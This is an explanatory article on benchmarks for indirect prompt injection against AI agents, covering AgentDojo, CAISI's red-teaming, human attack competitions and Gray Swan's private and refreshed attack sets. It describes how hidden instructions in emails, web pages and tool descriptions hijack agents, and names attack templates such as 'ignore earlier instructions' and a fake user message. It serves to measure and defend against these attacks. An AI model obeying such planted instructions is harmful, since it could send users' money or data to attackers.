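# Held-out, private and continuously refreshed attack sets for testing the security of AI agents

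## What an agent security benchmark consists of

An agent security benchmark is a standardised test of how often an attacker can take control of an AI agent. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it read a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or move money. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model chooses a tool, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

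That loop is vulnerable because the developer's rules, the user's request and the tools' output all reach the model as one run of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the problem to language models' lack of a formal way to separate instructions from data. A stranger who can email the user or edit a page the agent will read can put instructions in the email or page. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker tries to make the agent act for them by hiding instructions in content it processes, without writing to it directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, set out the technique and tried it on Bing Chat and on applications of their own.

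In a harmless example, Dana asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, which include a reminder from her dentist and a shop's newsletter. The newsletter's last line, in pale grey type, contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to leave out the dentist's message. If the assistant complies, Dana gets a summary without the reminder and no sign that anything went wrong. If the assistant had a payment tool and the hidden instruction asked for a payment instead, the same mechanism would send Dana's money to a stranger.

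### Scenario, attack string and judge

To count cases like Dana's, a benchmark needs a scenario, an attack string and a judge. The scenario consists of the user's task, the tools, the place where the attacker's text enters, and the attacker's goal. In Dana's case, these are summarising mail, a mailbox reader, the foot of a newsletter, and a missing reminder. The attack string is the text the attacker places at that entry point, and a benchmark's attack set is all the attack strings it runs. The judge is the program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. For Dana's mailbox, a few lines of code that search the summary for the word "dentist" would be enough.

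Each part can be public or secret independently of the other two. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes running public scenarios with new attack strings written by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. A company could instead put a well-known attack string into a scenario modelled on its own unpublished tools. Secrecy matters for the judge too, because a developer who knows that it looks only for a transfer to one account number can block that transfer and get a perfect score while the agent still follows attackers' other instructions. Secrecy protects only the part it covers, so if the strings are secret but the scenarios are public, a developer can still practise on the tasks, the tools and the attacker's goals.

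*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one part of a benchmark can change the result. The experiment kept the attack string, task, goal and judge identical and changed only where the string entered. It was placed either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, the short text that tells the model what the tool is for. Attacks on Google's Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the returned data and 74.6% through the description. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Among the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order when the entry point changed. For most models, testing returned data alone did not miss a large weakness (the median shortfall was 1.4 points), but a ranking based on one entry point may not hold for another.

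Benchmarks also differ in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a language model because a language model would have to read the attacked text, and an attack that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. But code recognises only the outcomes its writer anticipated. One of their attack goals has the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was 0%. For this reason, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports both a strict measure of success, which requires the attacker's action with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts botched attempts at it. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), argues for judging the agent's whole course of action instead of the state it leaves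 behind.

### What counts as one try

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. The definition is simple until someone asks what one try is. Suppose a benchmark has four scenarios and an evaluator makes five attempts at each, with these results:

| Scenario | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | fail | success | fail | success |
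| B | fail | success | fail | fail | fail |
| C | fail | fail | fail | success | fail |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Counted per attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%, because 5 of 20 attacks worked. Counted per scenario, it is 75%, because at least one attack worked in three of the four scenarios (A, B and C). Counted within two attempts, it is 50%, because only A and B had been compromised by then. All three figures are correct. The per-scenario ASR is the easiest to misread, because it can rise but never fall as the evaluator makes more attempts, so it means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it. An ASR "within k attempts" fixes that number in advance.

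The attempts may use different attack strings or repeat the same one, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. When CAISI ran attacks for five goals 25 times each, the average ASR rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

The success rate over k attempts has to be measured with extra runs. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success independently of the others, fits real results poorly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives a success rate of 3.1% for a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.0% within 15 attempts, where the formula gives about 38%. For CAISI's five goals, the formula gives practically 100% after 25 attempts. VentureBeat, reporting on an Anthropic system card of February 2026, put the rate without safeguards at 17.8% for a single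 attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula gives near certainty.

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Extra attempts at an easy scenario mostly succeed again, and extra attempts at a very hard one all fail, so repetition raises the ASR by less than the average chance of success suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure could raise it by more. Whatever the cause, nobody can convert one form of ASR into another without the underlying results.

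Comparing rates of different forms is misleading. Schneier's 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is a rate within 15 attempts, so it is not comparable to Sol's 3.1%. On the 15-attempt measure, Sol's figure is ten times as high. The unit can also be the whole agent. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker sums up one exercise both as a 100% success rate, because every agent broke at some point, and as one violation in 25 chats.

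### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo, released in June 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, has become the standard public test for indirect prompt injection. It simulates four environments, each with its own tools, invented data, user tasks (things a user might ask for) and injection tasks (things an attacker might want). Each scenario pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment, so the number of scenarios in an environment is its number of user tasks multiplied by its number of injection tasks. The 2024 columns below come from the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, and the current count from *SecOPD* (2026), which describes version 1.2.1.

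| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Scenarios, 2024 | Scenarios, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the growth is in Workspace. Some of it came from injection tasks about stealing data in bulk, which the original project adopted from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government fork of the code.

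The invented data contains placeholders at points that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or the text of a file. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which the software uses to put the attack only where the agent will have to look. When the agent has finished, a check written for that injection task inspects the environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether an email was sent or money was transferred. A separate check tests whether the agent did what the user wanted.

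The attack strings come from templates with a blank for the attacker's goal. The 2024 paper compares four: a bare to-do note, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a more emphatic version of that order borrowed from an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, and an "important message" that poses as a note from the user, addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task before the real one. Against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, each of the first three templates succeeded in under 6% of scenarios. The paper's tables give two different success rates for the important message, 47.7% and 57.7%. Much of its success depended on small details of wording. A version that named neither the user nor the model succeeded in 45.8% of scenarios, and versions that got either name wrong succeeded in about 23%.

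Other models of 2024 ranged from 33.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to under 1% for Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ solved only a quarter of the user tasks even with no attack present, and an agent that cannot complete tasks for its user will rarely complete them for an attacker. Its low figure is therefore not evidence that it resists attacks well.

A full run over the 629 scenarios cost about US$35 on GPT-4o, which partly explains the benchmark's popularity. Debenedetti and colleagues built it so that others could add attacks, and their documentation lists testing with the default attacks alone as an unsuitable use. Many evaluators nevertheless run the important-message template and report the result, as *SecOPD* does for its AgentDojo scores. Used this way, AgentDojo is a static benchmark, with a public attack set that does not change.

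### AgentDojo scores in 2026

AgentDojo is saturated for some models but not others. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported an ASR of 5% with extended reasoning on and 1% with it off. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 33%. xAI did not explain the rise, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, lists no AgentDojo result. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place.

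*The Agent Knew* (October 2026) reports results for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The standard attack succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss in 28.5% of scenarios. With an added rule against obeying instructions found in tool outputs, it succeeded in 26% of scenarios against gpt-oss and 7.7% against Google's Gemma-4.

The strongest closed models are mostly missing from this list, partly because their developers publish other tests. When VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of four large developers, only Meta's entry listed AgentDojo. Anthropic and OpenAI reported different injection tests, and Google reported none.

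Some of the low scores also need checking. *Render Before Reading* reports zero successful attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions, but the transcripts showed that the agent often put off payments whose details were unclear. The paper's experiments on that model instead use an instruction to act without asking for clarification, which reduces this inaction. Waiting makes an agent safer for the moment, but it is little evidence of how the agent will behave when its operator wants it to act unaided.

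The mix of scenarios also affects the overall attack success rate (ASR). In *The Agent Knew*, attacks on gpt-oss succeeded in 64% of Banking scenarios, 63% in Slack, 49% in Travel and 7% in Workspace. The unweighted average of these rates is 46%, but the overall ASR is 28.5% because Workspace now supplies 59% of all scenarios, up from 38% in 2024. With the 2024 mix and the same four rates, the overall ASR would be about 39%. Part of any improvement since 2024 may therefore come from the change in mix, at least for models that resist Workspace attacks much better than attacks in the other three groups.

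The scenarios also have defects. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a case in which the attack string overwrites the bill the user wants paid, so the agent fails the user's task whether or not it obeys the attacker. The tasks are also short, averaging about three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026).

A near-zero attack success rate does show that a model rarely obeys a template that has been on the internet since 2024 and that its developer may have trained against. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences, which the paper's own tailored attacks then beat in over 95% of cases. Willison (2026) wrote in June that even 6,000 failed attempts guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. It is still an open question how well a score on known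 attacks predicts a model's resistance to new ones.

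## Why known attacks succeed less often than new ones

In their January 2025 exercise, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested their new attack strings on a single model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was among the best in AgentDojo's results, and it resisted previously tried attacks much better than the version it replaced.

Their red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, then ran them on Workspace tasks they had set aside. Testing on separate tasks helps show whether an attack works generally or only exploits quirks of the tasks it was developed on. On the set-aside tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new attack 81%.

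The team developed the new attacks in the Workspace environment, but they also worked in Travel, Slack and Banking. CAISI took this as a sign that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target environment.

Each figure is for the best attack in its group, and CAISI did not state how many attacks the team wrote, how long the work took or how many tasks it set aside. The team held out tasks but practised on the same model that it later scored, so 81% is the rate for an attacker who can practise against the target, which anyone with an account can do if the model is sold to the public.

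### The human competition

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues opened the same kind of test to the public through an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. The organisers built 40 challenges from AgentDojo, each specifying a user task, an injection task, a model, and either one defence or none. The challenges used six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, xAI's Grok 4 and Cohere's Command A Reasoning. Some were offered at more than one reasoning setting, making ten configurations in all.

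The paper gives detailed results for five defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers that screen incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON raises an alarm, because the calls must have come from the data.

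A competitor typed an attack string into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell competitors that a defence might be running. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the string's length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The shortest successful string in each challenge won $200, and the top scorer won $8,000.

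Human competitors scored only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's, whereas the paper's automated attacks needed only the attacker's task. In the main text, Nasr and colleagues count human successes without the extra condition so that the two kinds of attack are comparable.

In a comparison across 29 combinations of task pair, model and defence, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in none, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. At least one human competitor succeeded in every combination, but the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

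The competition looks much less one-sided when success is counted per submission. In one Workspace scenario, 2.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with no defence, and 1.1% with MELON. The highest rate in the paper's tables is 43.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% for the same model without it. Five entries are 0.0%, but Nasr and colleagues also state that competitors beat every challenge, so those entries must result from rounding or the stricter scoring rule.

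### Known and new attacks on the same 2026 models

Developers have since released newer models, and *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new attacks on seven models, several of them from 2026. The team, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, started with a set of injections, most of which a working browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each of 1,024 tasks began with one unaltered injection. If it failed, a language model rewrote it based on what the agent had done, and this repeated until the attack succeeded or had used 64 attempts. The team set the criterion for success beforehand.

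The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded. It also separates rewritten attacks whose goal the agent could fulfil with its answer alone from those that required it to change something, such as a file or a message.

| Target model | As found, 1 attempt | Rewritten, answer goals | Rewritten, change goals | Rewritten, all goals (up to 64 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 40.57 | 7.90 | 30.66 |
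| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 81.43 | 28.52 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 86.00 | 59.45 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 96.86 | 83.51 | 92.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 98.00 | 82.13 | 93.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 96.86 | 90.03 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 97.00 | 91.41 | 95.41 |

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested still newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They say that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks replayed from a human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then wrote 100 new scenarios and had 16 cooperating agents search for a successful attack string, sharing 320 tries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the search succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against each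 of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, but the search still succeeded in 34% of scenarios against it. The replay and search results are not a matched comparison, because the team did not report replaying the old attacks in the new scenarios.

### Four causes of the gap

A new attack may do better because its author fitted it to the target. CAISI's exercise is good evidence for this. The red teamers wrote their attacks for one model, and AgentDojo scores a single attempt per scenario, so repetition during the test cannot explain the 70-point rise. But CAISI's post does not report how the same attacks did on another model. If they had worked equally well there, the rise would have come from better attacks in general rather than from fitting. Chen and colleagues ran their search separately against each of seven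 models, and it beat all seven on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, so some scenarios seem to be easy for any persistent attacker.

An OpenAI experiment in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of fitting attacks to their target. An attacker model got the same number of tries against a GPT-5-series model whether it made each attempt independently or saw the results of its earlier ones. It succeeded more often with feedback, most clearly when it had many tries. The test used messages that openly tried to override a developer's rules, not instructions hidden in content, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in agents.

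Another cause is training on public attacks. The clearest evidence is a comparison in Nasr and colleagues' tables between Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with additional training against templated injections. That training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's important-message attack from 35% to 5%, but reduced that of the automated search only from 100% to 96%. The second drop may understate the benefit, because the search had so many tries that it nearly always succeeded. The median number of queries before its first success rose from 14 to 37. Wallace and colleagues write that collections of attacks are small and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. They are arguing for OpenAI's alternative, a trained attacker that keeps producing new examples, but the MetaSecAlign figures fit their account.

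It is harder to tell why a known attack fails against a closed model, because outsiders cannot see the training data. In the same tables, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 mini, and the search succeeded 75% of the time. The model may have learned the public template, or it may have a general resistance that a long search overcomes, and these two results are not enough to determine which.

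The appearance of new techniques after a benchmark's release is the explanation with the least support, though it is the most intuitive. Nasr and colleagues looked through the strategies their automated search used and noticed none that was absent from the literature or the internet. *AutoPI* (2026) describes attacks on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B that succeeded in AgentDojo scenarios where the static attack had failed. Some used a fictional framing, and one was written entirely in French. Neither idea is new, but the default attack set included neither, so its narrowness matters more here than its age. Variety also has limits, since 54 of the 132 sub-techniques in *AutoPI* appeared in none of its successful attacks.

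Wallace and colleagues claim some novelty for their trained attacker, which planted text that imitated the target model's own reasoning. None of these experiments tested this cause directly, which would mean taking techniques published after a model's release and running them on that model unaltered.

The last cause is that new attacks usually get more tries. This may explain most of the gap in the 2025 competition. A single submission against GPT-5 had roughly a 2% chance of success or less in the published tables, much closer to the static attack's 0% than to the crowd's 100%. Kurakin and colleagues also found that success depended on the number of tries. Their attack broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments are 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred,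 as quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

Trying an old string repeatedly also raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, as CAISI's repeated runs showed. But Chen and colleagues compare one try of each found injection with up to 64 tries of its rewritten forms, so their figures combine the gain from rewriting with the gain from repetition. Replaying each found injection 64 times as well would have separated the two.

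### Does a low static score mean little?

Andy Zou of Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, argued in his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static tests give a "false sense of security". Nasr and colleagues use the same phrase. Their conclusion holds only if a system can have a low attack success rate without being resistant, new attacks succeed where the old ones fail, and the new attacks resemble those a deployed agent will face.

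A system can have a low attack success rate without being resistant, through overfitting or for more mundane reasons. In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2% because a spending cap cut its runs short. A defence can also look effective because the model already resists the attack being tested. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so every defence that the evaluators added to that model looked nearly perfect.

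New attacks usually succeed where old ones fail, but there are exceptions. *AutoDojo*, which has a language model rewrite attacks, sometimes got a lower attack success rate than the static attack, mostly against defences that the static attack already beat. It had to produce a string that differed from every string it started from, so it could not return the old one even when that was best. In *AgentCanary* (2026), two Claude models scored better when the attacks evolved in response to them. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.7 to 79.7 on a scale where higher is safer, perhaps because the revised attacks made it more cautious. However, those attacks came directly from the user, not through content the agent read.

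The most important exception to the inference is a system whose safety does not depend on recognising the attack. Progent, one of the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, works out from the user's request which tools the agent may call. If Dana asks for a summary of her mail, the agent may read messages but not send money, and no wording in the newsletter changes that. On agents built on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the static attack's success rate close to zero. The rewritten attacks did better against four of them but not against Progent, where they succeeded 7.7% of the time. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, the success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0%.

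So a low static score is stronger evidence of security when there is reason to expect that the attack's wording will not matter. Nasr and colleagues applied this reasoning when they left out defences such as CaMeL, which settle the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, in *AutoDojo*, Progent lowered the share of user tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points, and CaMeL lowered it more than any other defence on four of five models. A list of permitted tools also protects less when the user's own request needs the tool the attacker wants to use. If Dana asks the agent to pay a bill, the attacker can try to change the payee.

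A low static score is also a poor guide to which model is safer. In the results of Chen and colleagues, injections in their original form succeeded 0.59% of the time against both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, but after rewriting the rates were 78.81% and 95.41%. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher rate than either before rewriting and the lowest of all the models after it. Differences of one or two points near zero are almost no help in predicting the rates after rewriting. Larger differences can be informative. Across the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested without defences, static rates ranged from 0% to 35%, and the models with higher static rates also did no better against the search.

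The inference is most open to challenge in its premise about realism. A competitor in 2025 could watch the agent's reasoning and try again at once, with no penalty for failing. Someone who hides text on a web page seldom sees how the agent interpreted it, and the agent's operator may notice repeated attempts. The 100% may therefore overstate the danger. The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites support this objection, since they succeeded in at most 4% of tasks when used unchanged. Their results by goal also support it. Rewritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 had a success rate of 40.57% for goals that needed only an answer and 7.90% for goals that needed an action.

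Kurakin and colleagues tested their method with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target. It succeeded in about 89% of their own scenarios within 150 tries. Those scenarios had Google's external defences switched off and used harmless goals, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, to separate following a hidden instruction from recognising a harmful act. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with the external defences on, malicious goals and 25 tries, it succeeded in 6, or 7.5%. Several conditions changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would get a very different idea of the risk from a reader who saw only the other.

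The objection has weaknesses. Perplexity found its real injections through a classifier and a list of telltale phrases, so its collection probably underrepresents subtle attacks. Attackers also don't need to watch the victim's agent, because they can rehearse on their own copy of the product and plant only the finished text. CAISI's team did nearly this when it reached 81% on tasks it had not practised on. *AutoDojo* adds that attackers can get feedback from the results, since a thief who redirects payments can count the money arriving. Harmless goals can also lead to harmful outcomes. Kurakin and colleagues note that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine but together amount to ransomware.

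The competition's 100% means that at least one working attack existed for each of the 29 combinations, all of which had a static score of zero. It therefore does not predict how often a deployed agent will be hijacked. Neither figure measures how many real attackers would find a working attack, which depends on how many tries they get and what they can see.

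## Held-out, private, refreshed and generated sets told apart

A low score on well-known attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones, so evaluators look for sets of attacks that the developer has not prepared for. "Held-out" refers to whether the developer has used the attacks, "private" to who can read them, "refreshed" to whether anyone replaces them, and "generated" to when they are created, though evaluators often use the terms interchangeably.

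### What each word means

An attack set is held out from a system if nobody used its attacks to build or tune that system, even if the attacks are public. Holding attacks out avoids testing a system on attacks it was trained on. In March 2026, Gray Swan published 95 attack strings from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public red-teaming competition, as Dziemian (2026) announced in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. These strings are held out from every model whose training had ended by then, unless its developer had received them earlier. Once a company trains its next model on them, they are no longer held out from that model, and people outside the company may never find out.

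CAISI's red teamers held out AgentDojo tasks in a different sense. They did not practise on these tasks, but the tasks were public, so Anthropic could read them. This tests whether the red teamers' attacks work on new tasks, whereas holding attacks out from the developer tests whether the defence works against attacks the developer has not seen.

A set is private if its custodian, the body that holds it and runs it or controls access, withholds the text from the public. The developers of the tested models may or may not see it, and it stays private until somebody publishes or leaks it. Privacy protects against two threats. Anyone who copies a working attack string can use it, and text on the open web can unintentionally end up in a model's training data. Gray Swan cites the second threat on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests: "We keep benchmark items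 private so they stay out of training data." A private set need not be held out, however. Gray Swan gives AI companies some Arena attacks that the public cannot see, and Dziemian writes that the purpose is "to train defenses".

A refreshed set comes in dated editions that replace or extend one another. New editions counter ageing, the loss of value as developers learn to stop the old attacks and as new models and tools appear. Nobody can see the next edition early because it hasn't been written yet, so past editions don't need to stay secret. A custodian could publish each edition in full on the day it reports the scores, and the attacks would still have been new to every model it tested. The Arena's scenarios work roughly this way, since they are public and Gray Swan plans new ones for each round.

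An attack set is generated if an attacker model writes the strings while the test runs, as in the search by Kurakin and colleagues. Nobody, including the evaluator, can read the strings before the test, but the evaluator can keep, share or publish a log of them afterwards. Generation keeps the attacks from going out of date, because the attacker model responds to the system being tested, and it stops a developer from memorising exact strings. The attacks may still be familiar to the agent. If a company trains its agent against an attacker model and then tests it with the same model, the agent has already trained against similar attacks, even if no string repeats, so the test isn't held out in any useful sense. If the evaluator saves the strings and runs them again next month, they are an ordinary fixed set.

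Evaluators often use both fixed and generated attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one section on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), a fixed collection of attacks, and another on attackers that adapt to the model.

### Who gets what from the Arena

The Arena is a useful main example because its organisers set different rules for different recipients. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios, covering agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. From the successful attacks they built a benchmark of 2,679 strings. They then released the material as follows:

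- The public gets the evaluation kit, which contains the scenarios and judges but not the benchmark's attack strings.
- The public also gets the 95 strings, which succeeded against Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B and did not transfer to any closed model.
- Each partner laboratory gets the complete attack data on its own models and on open-weight models.
- The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI get everything.
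- Anyone else can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark.

Dziemian says the team chose those 95 attacks because publishing them does not compromise proprietary systems. That is reasonable but not conclusive. The team ran each attack only once per model and reports that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model, so one failure does not prove that an attack can never work. The choice also does not protect people who run agents on Qwen, against which all 95 attacks have succeeded.

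The public sample contains 95 attacks, about 3.5% of the benchmark, and is unrepresentative by design. None of these attacks is known to beat a closed model, so the developer of a closed model learns almost nothing from a score near zero about how the model would do on the other 2,584.

The two government bodies receive the full data, which Gray Swan also holds, so that they can run the whole benchmark independently. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will also use the data to advise on the design of later competitions and to improve its own measurements.

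The organisers also promised to "endeavor to deliver quarterly updates" with new scenarios and the latest models. By December 2026 the changelog on Gray Swan's tracker listed results for an "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0", but the contents seem to have changed before that. TechFeed, a Japanese digest summarising another outlet's report, says Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, compared with 41 and 2,679 in the March paper. It also reports that this test replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated the older benchmark. The digest's counts need checking against Anthropic's own document, but anyone quoting a Gray Swan score should still name the edition.

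### The earlier plan for ART

ART came from a competition in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, selected 4,700 attacks across 44 scenarios, some typed directly to the agent and some hidden in content it read. They planned to "publicly release the test cases along with a private leaderboard". With a private leaderboard, the custodian runs the hidden test itself and publishes only the scores. Their stated aims were to prevent misuse and overfitting to known attacks.

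The plan does not make clear whether the attack strings would be public. Zou and colleagues define the benchmark as the environments and the working attacks, so "test cases" could include both, and releasing them together would defeat both aims. If the phrase means only the scenarios, the plan is close to what the Arena later offered outsiders. This narrower reading better fits Zou and colleagues' stated intention to maintain ART as a private leaderboard, updated through future competitions. The plan also does not distinguish the public from the laboratories whose models are being tested. The Arena's rules settle both points and set a quarterly target for updates, whereas the ART plan promised only regular ones.

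Both teams published some examples. The ART paper prints shortened versions of attacks that beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Arena paper outlines its most reusable templates but omits their text to prevent misuse. It also quotes short examples of three common strategies.

The table below compares these two designs with AgentDojo, with a test that a developer runs on its own model, and with attacks written during testing. The developer-run test is Anthropic's internal browser test, which VentureBeat lists as having 129 environments.

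| Design | What the public sees | What the tested model's developer sees | Who can read every attack string | Do the attacks change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with its default attacks | Everything | Everything | Everyone | No |
| Arena, 2026 | Scenarios, judges, 95 strings | The same; a partner also sees attacks on its own models and on open-weight models | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Quarterly editions planned |
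| ART, as planned in 2025 | "Test cases" and scores | The same as the public | Gray Swan, and everyone if "test cases" includes the strings | Updates planned through later competitions |
| Anthropic's browser test | Results | Everything | Anthropic | 129 environments for two successive Opus models |
| Attacker model writing during the test | Whatever the evaluator publishes | The same, unless the developer is the evaluator | The evaluator, after the test | New strings in every run |

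### Hard cases

Anthropic's browser test is private in that outsiders cannot see it, but Anthropic, which has the most to gain from a good score, can read all of it. Whether the test is also held out depends on how strictly Anthropic separates the people who tune the model from the people who test it, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for that. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 were each tested on 129 environments. If these were the same environments, the older model's failures could have guided work on the newer one even if no attack strings entered the training data.

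The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 on Anthropic's 129 scenarios. The rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is higher, but that figure counts 15 attempts and comes from different scenarios, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's test is too easy.

The Arena's rules create a harder problem, because some attacks withheld from one company are given to another as training material. Suppose that in a set of 100 attacks, ten first succeeded against laboratory A's models, ten against laboratory B's, 50 against open-weight models, and 30 against other companies' closed models. If A and B are both partners, each receives 60 attacks: the ten that succeeded against its own models and the 50 that succeeded against open-weight models. Each has 40 attacks it has not seen, but only 30 are unseen by both. If the custodian runs all 100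 on both companies' next models, neither model faces a fully held-out test. A fair comparison would use the 30 that neither company received.

The real proportions may be no better. Dziemian and colleagues note that attacks on less robust models dominate their benchmark. Open-weight models were generally among the less robust, so partners may well receive a large share of the benchmark. Anthropic, which proposed the competition, reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an "external benchmark" from Gray Swan. "External" describes only who built the test, so if that benchmark draws on the Arena, a reader would also want the score on the attacks that Anthropic never received.

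Even the unseen part of the benchmark may contain old techniques in new wording. When Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-duplicates, they found 63 built on one template, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation with a fake control panel. One competitor had written all 63, and with small changes the template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Because the attacks are divided by the model they beat, a partner can train on the versions that beat its own model and then be tested on other versions in the "held-out" part.

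These attacks still literally meet the definition, because the developer never used those exact strings. A claim that attacks are held out should therefore specify whether it applies to the exact strings, the templates or the underlying techniques. The Arena's attacks reduce to 27 broad strategies, and a set of new strings may contain only strategies the developer has already seen. Reworded versions of old techniques are still worth testing. Two of the Arena's three most successful strategies were forms of social engineering that researchers had discussed well before the competition, and a model that is still vulnerable to them has a real weakness. However, resistance to them is weaker evidence that a model would resist techniques nobody has tried on it.

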